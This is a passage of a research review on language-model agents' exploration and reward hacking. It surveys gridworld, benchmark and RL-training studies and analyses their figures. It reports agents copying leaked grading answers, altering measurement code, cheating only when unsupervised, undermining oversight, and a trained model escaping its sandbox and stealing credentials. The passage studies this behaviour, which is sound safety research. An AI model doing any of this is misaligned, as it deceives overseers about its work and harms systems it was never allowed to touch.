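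Schmied and colleagues looked at the reasons, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt named every button and listed all earlier presses and rewards. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses. When they had to answer without reasoning first, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

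The main cause was greediness, meaning that the models settled on the best of the few buttons they had already tried. The smallest model also tended to copy whatever action appeared most often in its input, even if that action earned little reward. When the record contained many repetitions of one button, it chose that button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. In the sales-file example, ten repetitions of the old routine in the record could therefore lead a small model to continue with it, because an agent's habits can come from its context as well as its weights.

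Schmied and colleagues also tested whether the largest model knew better than it acted. They asked it to use an established method called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. A common form of UCB gives each button a value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the agent has pressed this button. Suppose the agent has pressed green ten times, with an average reward of 0.5, and blue once, with a reward of 0.3. Green's value is 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 and blue's is 0.3 + 2.19 = 2.49, so the method picks blue, because one press reveals little about it. A button that the agent has never pressed takes priority over both.

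The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. In 58% of those correct cases, it pressed the best button it had already tried, and it pressed the right one in only 21%. (The paper's introduction gives the first of these figures as 64%.) The two choices can differ only when the right button is untried, so the model calculated that it should try something new and then didn't. This matters for the foldsheets example, where the agent's reasoning was supposed to lead to a trial. Reasoning makes an action more likely, but the model can still choose a familiar one instead.

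Further reinforcement learning on bandit tasks helped somewhat, raising the smallest model's coverage of ten buttons by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates. Adding a one-point bonus for pressing an untried button during this training increased coverage from 50% to 70%. The simplest remedy, having the model try every button once at the start, worked best. The largest model then did nearly as well as UCB, so it had struggled to gather the information rather than to use it.

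A bandit tests only the last part of the agent loop. The buttons are labelled with colours, and the agent can't infer from pretraining or a description which one gives high rewards. In the sales-file example, by contrast, the agent had reasons to expect foldsheets to help. Schmied and colleagues note that 50 presses are too few for their hardest version, which has 20 buttons. They expect their findings to carry over to larger models, but they tested only small and medium-sized ones.

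Astra's results, however, make it very unlikely that today's leading models share the general weakness. Astra worked out dozens of unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people, which an agent that stuck with the first few controls it tried could not do. But the agent has to experiment in those games because it starts without any solution. An agent that already has a decent button or a working routine can carry on without trying anything else, and ARC-AGI-3 even rewards agents for skipping tests that turn out to be unnecessary.

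It is therefore unclear whether newer models still settle too early in that situation. One could test this by giving an agent a routine that works, then adding a better tool with a meaningless name and no description. An agent that keeps to the routine over hundreds of similar tasks has the same weakness as the Gemma models, however well it does when it is stuck.

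## Do language-model agents take loopholes that nobody trained them to take?

Language-model agents take loopholes in tasks that, as far as outsiders can tell, their developers never trained them on. The rate ranges from almost never to most runs, depending on the model and the task. The evidence is clearest when the agent has been told its goal. In the small grid worlds where researchers stated no goal, much of what looks like exploitation is probably confusion.

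An agent may overlook a loophole, notice it and decline to use it, or take it. The score shows only whether the agent took it. In the maze with the seedlings, an agent that keeps to the old route scores 8 whether it overlooked the open door or saw it and spared the plants. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a record of what the agent looked at or wrote in its reasoning.

### The grid worlds in text

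Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into text versions of the nine environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, each a small map drawn in characters. In most, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 point per step. Five of the nine offer an option that the designer did not want the agent to use. The other four test other difficulties and have no separate hidden reward.

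| Environment | The unwanted option | The hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | A short route crosses a tile that costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present | Charges 30 points for the tile every time |
| Boat Race | Stepping back and forth over one arrow earns as much as sailing round the track | Counts net clockwise movement |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket over the agent's head makes every plant look watered | Counts the plants that really are watered |
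| Side Effects | The shortest route pushes a box into a corner, where it stays stuck | Deducts 10 points for the stuck box |
| Safe Interruptibility | A button disables a tile that stops the agent half the time | Ignores episodes in which the tile stopped the agent |

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B: Instruct, which answers fairly directly, and Thinking, which reasons at length first. Each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in every environment. The prompt identified the model as the letter A in a grid, listed the four moves, and showed the current map with the last four maps and moves. It gave no goal, reward or key to the symbols, whereas even the ARC-AGI-3 prompt states that the model is playing a game and should win. Çağatan and Zhao left this information out because the environments have been public since 2017, and a model that recognised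 one might imitate the safe behaviour it had read about.

The table gives the average observed reward, followed by the hidden reward.

| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.81 / 0.41 | 28.09 / 13.39 | 22.49 / 5.39 | 25.80 / 12.30 |
| Boat Race | −18.98 / −14.00 | 9.43 / 12.66 | −19.94 / −9.06 | 24.07 / 48.42 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.72 / 3.64 | 13.26 / 3.41 | 5.01 / 5.01 | 7.78 / 3.78 |
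| Side Effects | 37.42 / 28.52 | 41.18 / 34.78 | 42.40 / 34.10 | 32.32 / 22.82 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.55 / −45.92 | −33.36 / −17.77 | −8.92 / 30.41 | −1.64 / 41.27 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that models game their objectives without training on the task. In Absent Supervisor, for example, all four models score much higher on observed reward than on hidden reward, but such a gap can arise without gaming.

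### A short route that costs points

The gap in Absent Supervisor is easier to interpret with scores for each route, which Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, provides for the same environment. The long route takes 9 steps and earns 41 points on both measures. The short route takes 3 steps, so it earns 47 points when no supervisor is present and 47 − 30 = 17 when one is. Its hidden reward is always 17. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, which gives these averages:

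| Strategy | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route | 32 | 17 |
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Take the short route only when the supervisor is absent | 44 | 29 |

Only the last strategy exploits the supervisor's absence. Çağatan and Zhao report that the four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, which is closer to the first strategy. GPT-5-mini's two scores differ by 14.7 points, which corresponds to 49 unpunished crossings of the tile in 100 episodes, so it crossed almost every time the supervisor was absent. But it also crossed when the supervisor was present, and its observed reward of 28.09 is well below the 41 points the safe route would have earned.

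A model that takes the shortest path to the letter G, without any information about what the tile does, would produce the same pattern. The prompt never included the model's reward, so the model could not have learned about the penalty from experience either. GPT-5-mini took the unsafe route, but its scores provide no evidence that it had detected the loophole.

### Two cells or a whole lap

Boat Race gives 3 points each time the agent enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and deducts 1 point for each step. Stepping onto an arrow and back off it therefore earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, or 25 points in 50 steps, the same as sailing round the track. The hidden reward is about 0 for the back-and-forth loop and 50 for steady clockwise sailing.

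Qwen3 Thinking followed the track almost perfectly, scoring 24.07 observed and 48.42 hidden. In an episode that Çağatan and Zhao describe in detail, GPT-5-mini instead started looping between two cells after step 36. It noted in its reasoning at steps 39 and 40 that it had been going back and forth, but it continued.

The averages do not fit very well with the idea that GPT-5-mini noticed and took a loophole, although that is how it looks. A model that exploited the loop throughout would score about 25 in observed reward and 0 in hidden reward. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 and 12.66, so it made some progress round the track and earned less than half of the reward available to it. It probably got stuck. With more reasoning effort, its hidden reward rose to 21.2. Çağatan and Zhao call this comparable to 12.66, but it is two-thirds higher.

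### Can an agent game a goal that nobody stated?

One could answer yes from behaviour alone, since an agent can exploit a loophole without knowing anything about the score. The boat that circled in the CoastRunners lagoon exploited the game's scoring even though it had no concept of a race.

But the boat circled because it had been trained to earn points. In the text grid worlds, the models were neither trained on the reward nor shown it, so the reward can't explain what they did. A model might still have guessed an objective from the map and exploited a loophole in that objective, but a gap between two scores isn't enough to show this.

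Çağatan and Zhao think capable models did infer the task. The models correctly identified some symbols, such as L for lava, and Qwen3 Thinking completed laps without instructions. As a direct test, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3 Instruct that its objective was to complete laps, and its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. This is still far below the 48.42 that Qwen3 Thinking reached with no stated goal, so they conclude that the missing goal was not the main problem.

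The results support at least as well the conclusion that Qwen3 Instruct was not exploiting the reward. Before it was told the goal, its observed reward was −19.94 in a game where simple repetition earns 25. Stating the goal raised that reward to 6.82 and closed 31 of the 57 points between the two models. If Qwen3 Instruct had already been exploiting the reward, it would have had little to gain from playing as intended. The rest of the gap may simply reflect a lack of skill at tracking its position on a text map. The test covered only one model in one environment, so it is still unknown whether GPT-5-mini would leave its two-cell loop if told to finish laps.

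DeepMind's researchers had considered a similar objection in the original study, asking how an agent could know that the bucket was not a clever solution, like turning on a sprinkler. They answered that the problems are deliberately unfair, because people want agents to follow the spirit of an objective even when its wording is faulty. This defence works when the agent has a faulty objective but is weaker when it has no objective at all.

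Tomato Watering is the best candidate for real exploitation among the untrained models. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was almost four times its hidden reward, so it must have spent time under the bucket, where its map showed every plant as watered. It may have guessed that it should water the plants and stayed there because the job looked done. Or it may have sought out the bucket. Qwen3 Instruct's two scores are identical, so it evidently never used the bucket, but the scores don't show whether it recognised the bucket and left it alone.

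### Safe by mistake

Misunderstanding can also make an agent look safer than it is. In Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3 Thinking had a hidden reward of 41.27, close to the maximum. It walked straight over the tile that might stop it and left the button alone, as the designers wanted. But Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it mistook the tile, marked I, for an item to collect. When the tile stopped it, the model concluded that it had picked the item up.

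An agent that understands the map has good reason to use the button as a loophole. The direct route earns 42 points if the agent gets past the tile and about −50 if it doesn't, for an average of −4. The detour over the button takes four more steps but always earns 38. In Gallego's version, the prompt described the layout and how the actions worked, and included an instruction to reach the target efficiently. In the uninterrupted episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the target by way of the button. So Qwen3 Thinking's safe behaviour may well depend on its not knowing what the button and the tile do.

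Gallego's experiments also show that an agent may avoid an unwanted option once it learns that something is wrong with that option. In Side Effects, pushing the box into the corner earns 45 points on the observed score and 35 on the hidden one, while a slightly longer route earns 43 on both. With fixed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly pushed the box into the corner. Gallego then added a single-bit warning after each unsafe step, which didn't explain the danger, and let the model revise its own written rules between rounds. After three rounds, both models typically took the longer route. Before the warnings, the models had little reason to think that the box mattered, so pushing it into the corner was not a choice to disregard it.

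The method worked less well in Absent Supervisor, where Gemini typically took the safe route by the end but Sonnet's median hidden reward reached only 25. In Boat Race, both models sailed clockwise by default. When Sonnet could reflect only on its reward, without warnings, its typical observed reward fell from 10 to −5 and its hidden reward from 20 to −10. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, but it was not a successful exploit because the observed reward also fell.

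### What happened when the models trained on the reward

The evidence that models exploit loopholes is much stronger when they are trained on the reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in four of the environments. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which runs a group of attempts from the same starting point (four here) and reinforces the behaviour in those that score above the group's average. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum and did not show the gap that appeared later.

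In Boat Race, the models soon found the back-and-forth loop and kept repeating it. The two larger models ended with an observed reward of about 22, close to the maximum of 25, and a hidden reward near 0. This time the scores match what successful exploitation would produce, and training on the reward explains why the models learned the loop.

Results varied more in Absent Supervisor. The two smallest models had hidden rewards near zero, far below their observed rewards. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, and the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, although computing costs ended its training early.

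Those last two figures, though approximate, suggest that the largest model was learning the actual loophole, which is to behave well only under supervision. An agent that always takes the short route can't average more than 32, so the model must often have taken the long route when the supervisor was present. Its two scores still differ by 15 points, the difference expected if it crossed the tile every time the supervisor was absent. Both scores fit an agent that always crosses when unsupervised and takes the long route in about two-thirds of supervised episodes.

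Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. A language model can already read the map and head for the nearest apparent reward. The first strategy that gets any reward outscores the other attempts in its group, so GRPO reinforces it and the model stops producing alternatives. In Island Navigation, the smaller models mistook water for the goal. Entering the water ended the episode, which lost them fewer points than wandering for longer, so training reinforced heading for the water.

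Çağatan and Zhao tried several standard remedies, all of which failed: a method that gives credit to individual steps, a longer history, and a bonus for more varied output. A stronger bonus made the models write nonsense. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration made the model look around more at first, but the model settled on the short route once it had found it.

Better exploration would not make the agents safe. In Boat Race, laps earn no more than the loop, so a model that discovered them would have no reason to prefer them. In Absent Supervisor, better exploration would help an agent that always takes the short route, since the long one earns more on average. But the strategy with the highest observed reward is to take the short route only when nobody is watching, and perfect exploration would lead a reward-maximising agent to that strategy.

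The original results fit this account. DeepMind's researchers trained A2C and Rainbow for a million steps in each environment. Both agents learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent, go back and forth instead of finishing the boat race, ignore the box, and use the bucket. A2C also learned to press the button that disables interruption, but Rainbow was indifferent to it.

These agents were tested in the same environments they trained in, so the loopholes were not new to them by the time of the test. The results show that both kinds of agent find loopholes when trained on a faulty reward, but not what a frozen policy would do with a loophole that appeared only after training.

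One of the original environments did change between training and testing, by moving a bridge over a lake of lava one square. Rainbow and A2C then averaged −72.5 and −78.5, and in some runs the agent headed straight into the lava or pushed against the same wall for the whole episode. The untrained language models scored between −54.67 and −6.54 in the text version, but their episodes were half as long, so aimless wandering lost them half as many points. The moved bridge was also an obstacle, not a new opportunity.

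### When the agent knows its task

Agents that use a computer usually have an explicit task, so there is much less doubt about what they are trying to do. In 2025, Palisade Research found that reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, gamed a chess environment. Some of them interfered with the chess program instead of relying only on moves on the board.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured such behaviour across 13 models. The agent works in a sandbox with a command line and Python, and has 15 minutes per task. The four families of tasks are processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. Every task has an honest solution, unlike the coding tasks in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which cannot be passed without cheating.

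Thaman's environment copies a common weakness of public benchmarks, leaving files used for grading where the agent can read them, and adds no special traps. Software checks each run's log for six kinds of exploit, including using leaked answers, inventing the output of a required step, and altering the code that measures the result. A grader outside the environment separately recomputes the answer, so a run can be both correct and exploitative. Thaman manually checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs, and agreed with the software on 47 of the flagged runs and all of the unflagged ones.

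Each task also has a harder variant with more data, tighter limits and more distractions. The openings for exploits are the same in both.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
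| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The models whose post-training relied most on reinforcement learning took loopholes at the highest rates. Even so, DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not take them on about six out of seven standard tasks. The two models that never took a loophole could still have a true rate as high as 1.3%, given the number of runs.

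The habit of looking around can lead an agent to loopholes as well as useful tools. In the foldsheets example, an agent listed a folder and found a useful program. In one of o3's runs, the task was to search a large log. o3 listed the task folder, found a grading file that contained the answers, and copied them. This took two commands, while the honest method takes about eight.

In 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning, the model explicitly justified the exploit, typically on the grounds that the shortcut was more efficient. These agents had noticed the option but may not have seen it as illegitimate. The task description did not mention the grading file, so o3 had no instruction to leave it alone. Altering the measurement code is harder to excuse by the lack of an instruction.

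All 13 models exploited more often on the hard tasks, though for models with exploit rates near zero the increase is too small to be reliable on its own. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones. Thaman infers that agents turn to exploits when honest work becomes more complicated than the shortcut. If so, they had been declining at least some loopholes on the standard tasks. But an agent that works longer on a problem also opens more files, so it may notice loopholes it had missed, and the exploit rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

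Closing the loopholes reduced the overall exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. This suggests that many exploits had saved agents effort on work they were able to do without them.

### Noticing a loophole and using it anyway

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the three outcomes because they planted a known shortcut in each task and looked for signs that the agent had recognised it. The agent had to build a model that predicts a value from a table of data and raise its score on a public test set. In one task, rows from the same source, such as one customer, appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so the agent could average that source's known values instead of learning a general rule. This raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new sources.

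Seven agents took such shortcuts in 57.1% of runs overall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and GPT-5.4 had a rate of 50.0%. Two AI judges decided which runs counted, and a third judge, from a model family that was not tested, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%.

In half of the runs, agents were asked only to improve the public score, so an agent that used the shortcut was roughly following the prompt. The other half added a rule against exploiting leaks and duplicated data. This rule removed most of the ambiguity, but the rate of shortcut use fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. In the runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time. They named the shortcut or questioned the method but still submitted the result.

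GPT-5.4's results are the best evidence that agents sometimes notice a shortcut and decline to take it. The rule cut its cheating rate from 62.2% to 37.8%. Merely drawing the agent's attention to the shortcut should not have lowered the rate, so the agent must have held back in some runs where it would otherwise have cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4% with the rule, so a warning does not reliably make an agent decline.

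The 42.9% of runs without a shortcut can't all be counted as restraint, because an agent that barely attempts the task has little opportunity to find a loophole. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of shortcuts, 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. When it did record experiments, it took the shortcut 46.8% of the time.

BAITBENCH's rates are far higher than Thaman's, but the models are different, and BAITBENCH's shortcuts lie in data the agent has to study anyway. The two therefore can't be combined into a general rate of cheating, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against combining rates in this way. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that whether agents exploit anything depends largely on the task. On one of its tasks the auditors confirmed exploits in most runs, while on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, no agent exploited anything. Where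 an opening existed, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly wrote training examples based on test questions they had failed, while GPT models more often repeated a run with different random settings and kept the best result.

An audit of five agent benchmarks, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), found that violations generally became more common with successive releases until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, although the rates also depended on what each task left open. Violations can also affect systems outside the benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

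It is hard to establish that nobody trained a model to take a particular loophole. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that outside researchers can't see the companies' training environments, so they can't tell how much exploitation carries over from exploits that training rewarded. It is easier to observe whether an agent noticed a loophole. In Thaman's manual check, the agent in each of the three wrongly flagged runs had listed a folder of grading files but not used them. A benchmark that counted such runs separately could distinguish agents that decline a loophole from agents that never look.

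## Do language-model agents discover loopholes, recall them, or repeat a rewarded habit?

In *Maco-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for coding agents, one agent had to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The project folder's Git history, a record of past changes to the code, contained the official fix. The agent looked up this fix, edited the faulty function and checked the result.

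The agent may have worked out from the folder that the history would contain the answer. Or it may have recalled the trick, since programmers often write about searching old changes. It may also have been repeating a habit of finding ready-made answers that RL post-training had rewarded. The same kinds of exploit appeared in *Maco-RL*'s training runs and benchmark runs, which fits a rewarded habit but also fits recall, since a model that already knew the trick would use it in both places.

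If a language-model agent exploits loopholes by repeating a rewarded habit, it is more like a reinforced policy than a simple contrast between the two suggests. It would resemble a maze policy that learned to walk through gaps and goes through a new door without comparing routes.

### Looking, recognising and using

An agent takes a loophole deliberately only if it looks in the right place, recognises what it has found and decides to use it:

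P(take) = P(look) × P(recognise | look) × P(use | look and recognise).

Suppose an agent looks in 30% of runs, recognises half of the loopholes it comes across and uses 10% of those it recognises. It then takes a loophole in 1.5% of runs. If RL post-training makes it look in 60% of runs and use 40% of the loopholes it recognises, the rate rises eightfold to 12%, although the agent is no better at recognising loopholes.

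Discovery and recall are competing explanations of how an agent recognises a loophole. A rewarded habit mainly affects how often the agent looks for loopholes and whether it uses the ones it finds, so one run can involve both a habit and a discovery. Habits also vary in breadth, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a shortcut learned on one task can become a general tendency to pursue whatever an evaluator will reward.

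The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Loopholes in invented rules | Effect of RL post-training | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The agent takes them once it has seen enough to work them out | Improves reasoning, whether or not the training tasks had loopholes | Misses a loophole when its record of earlier results is cut short |
| Recall | The agent rarely takes them | Small | Tries a well-known trick where it doesn't work |
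| Rewarded habit | The agent takes them only if the habit is broad | Large if the training tasks had loopholes | Cheats when honest work would be just as easy |

### Before and after reasoning training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner, tests the effect of RL post-training in eight settings, five of them outside coding.

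| Setting | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Data entry (coding) | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Programming, easy and hard (two coding settings) | Submitting code that passes every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link more often from an angry customer than from a friendly one |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a different email assistant, more often than one that recommends a different Slack assistant |
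| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that the prompt links to high reward |

The researchers compared four pairs of models in which the developer had made the second model by giving the first RL reasoning training: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think. The second model exploited more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, 32%, possibly because the earlier version had already learned from reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The DeepSeek pair had the next smallest, 56%.

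Across the pairs, exploit rates rose in all but one setting. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding settings. All the models had practised on mathematics and coding problems during RL, so a habit learned there would produce this pattern. Greater ability could also produce it, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on complicated tasks, such as data entry, to exploit them. A third possible cause is the style of reasoning that RL teaches, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't separate its effect from that of rewarded exploits.

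Anthropic said that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 writes code tailored to particular test cases at least partly because RL training had rewarded this. Anthropic can inspect the training runs, so its statement is better evidence of a rewarded habit than a comparison made by people outside the company.

If agents found these exploits by careful thought, more reasoning should have made a clear difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models with low and high reasoning effort (2,480 and 16,000 tokens for some of them). All six exploited more overall at high effort, but for three of them the error bars overlapped, and every model exploited less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models exploited as much or more with no reasoning. These results are only weak evidence against discovery, because the tests measure willingness to use a loophole better than ability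 to find one. The researchers deliberately chose exploits that were easy to carry out, and in one of the multiple-choice settings the prompt names the wrong answer that will score well.

The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. In the three settings with an impossible task, they gave the agent a way out, such as skipping that task. OpenAI's and xAI's models then exploited much less, while the other models' rates stayed about the same or rose slightly. In data entry, this change brought rates below 3% for every model except Grok, which fell to 7%. Forbidding the specific exploit reduced the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting, the prohibition cut rates almost to zero, so an instruction could override whatever habit these agents had, which is not possible with the maze policy. The prohibition made much less difference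 in the programming settings. This is consistent with a stronger habit there, but agents may also treat passing every test as part of the job.

### The same pretraining, a different exploit rate

Differences between models with the same pretraining are hard to explain by recall alone. Thaman's benchmark includes two such models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. V3's post-training relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On standard tasks, R1-Zero used exploits about 23 times as often as V3, and the gap was at least 11 percentage points in each family of tasks.

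However, fine-tuning may have made V3 less likely to exploit loopholes, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. The gap is also far larger than the 56% increase from V3 to R1 in the eight settings. R1 and R1-Zero are separate models and the tasks differ, so neither figure measures the general effect of reinforcement learning.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Exploit rates rose moderately up to four steps and then sharply at five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can't confirm its own result. A habit that ignored the situation would not produce a jump at that point. The agents were probably responding to whether they could check their results, though a longer chain also gives them more work to avoid.

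### Where the first exploit comes from

Reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the model has tried it, so something else must produce the first attempt. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine several numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the puzzle file and the code that checks the answer, so it can solve the puzzle as given, change the target to an easier number, or rewrite the check so that any answer passes.

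With reinforcement learning (RL) alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the check, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start of RL. During RL, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to 80–90%, while Llama 3.1 8B's stayed near zero. A test just before RL would have missed the effect of the examples.

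The examples may also have determined which trick the models used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained on them, cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the check. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to cheat without them, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Its trick is more likely to be a discovery, because the model had not just been shown it. But the two models also differ in size, so the examples may not explain why their tricks differed.

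Text that describes cheating without demonstrating it can also change how often a model cheats. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued training pretrained models on invented documents that described Claude either as often cheating for reward or as never doing so. In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of exploits from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the other set lowered it to 3.5%.

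More realistic post-training removed the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting a test, and left only small effects on milder behaviour. But documents about a cheating Claude may leave an inclination that later training can bring out. When Hu and colleagues trained models in a toy environment that encouraged exploitation, those that had earlier trained on these documents ended up seeking reward much more often than the rest.

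Teaching a model specific tricks is a more direct test of recall. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described several exploits to some models in their prompt. They taught the exploits to other models through synthetic documents before RL, so those models had to recall them. All the models then trained on coding tasks where the exploits worked.

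*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them in most runs, even though the prompt asked them not to. When the models were instead taught about the exploits through training on about 70,000 documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them and the two GPT-OSS models did not. Before RL, training on the documents hardly increased exploitation unless the prompt mildly encouraged it.

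### Exploits that carry over

Exploits learned in one setting can spread to others. An early example is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). According to Hu and colleagues, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that called for increasingly sophisticated exploits. The training made the models exploit the remaining tasks more, and it could lead them to alter their own reward function.

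MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which had learned to exploit coding tasks also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine oversight. In a replication by Golechha and colleagues, models consistently learned to exploit the tasks but did not consistently misbehave elsewhere. In one test, the model could invent a legal violation by a human colleague so that the firm would expand its AI trading programme. Two training runs of the smaller Olmo model produced rates of 65% and 39% for this behaviour, and two runs of the larger one produced 25% and 15%. Rates on the other tests were mostly far lower.

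Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the wider effect more clearly with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model. Models that trained on a version of the tasks without loopholes did not become more misaligned. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. These models learned the same exploits but behaved elsewhere about as well as models that had never learned to exploit. (The UK institute found no measurable benefit from this method in its own models.)

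When Jose and Stastny put a similar message into about 56,000 documents before RL, the models described exploitation favourably but became more misaligned after RL. They also learned to exploit sooner, after 10 to 15 updates in nearly every run.

The comparison with the maze policy is limited because a maze policy that learns to walk through gaps can't learn whether it has permission. In the inoculation result, reward strengthened the same outward behaviour with and without the inoculation prompt, but the language models learned different things from it.

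The most detailed case of a broad habit is Hacker-Opus, a large Claude model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained it on 80 environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. Yet in tests with no clear grader, Hacker-Opus appeared to behave well.

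Habit is a good explanation of why Hacker-Opus went after the answer key, but not of how it found its way through a particular network. That must have depended on what the model saw there, and probably on knowledge of hacking from pretraining. One weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that the earlier version had also had less reinforcement learning of any kind. Jose and Stastny's training on tasks without loopholes is the sort of control that addresses this, though on a much smaller scale.

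Hacker-Opus also often wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to satisfy the grader. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Versions of several leading models have reasoned about the grader during training without being prompted. Some networks evidently learn to pursue reward, at least as a means to something else, though TurnTrout argued that a network trained on reward need not value it.

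### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the three explanations by testing the same loophole in familiar and invented forms, on models with different RL training. ARC-AGI-3 shows that one can build games with invented rules, but its games aren't designed to test whether agents exploit loopholes.

In the familiar form, the agent closes support requests, and a counter adds a point each time. Each request takes five steps, so handling each request once earns 10 points in 50 steps. The agent can also reopen a finished request and close it again in two steps for another point. Repeating this with a single request earns 23 points in the same 50 steps, but the hidden reward falls from 10 to 1 because it counts different requests.

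The invented form has the same states, moves and rewards, but unnamed coloured shapes replace the requests, and the agent must find out what each move does. Both prompts would state the goal, since the text grid worlds showed that an exploit is hard to interpret when the agent has no stated objective. The agent would first play with double counting switched off, so that it has a working routine before the loophole opens.

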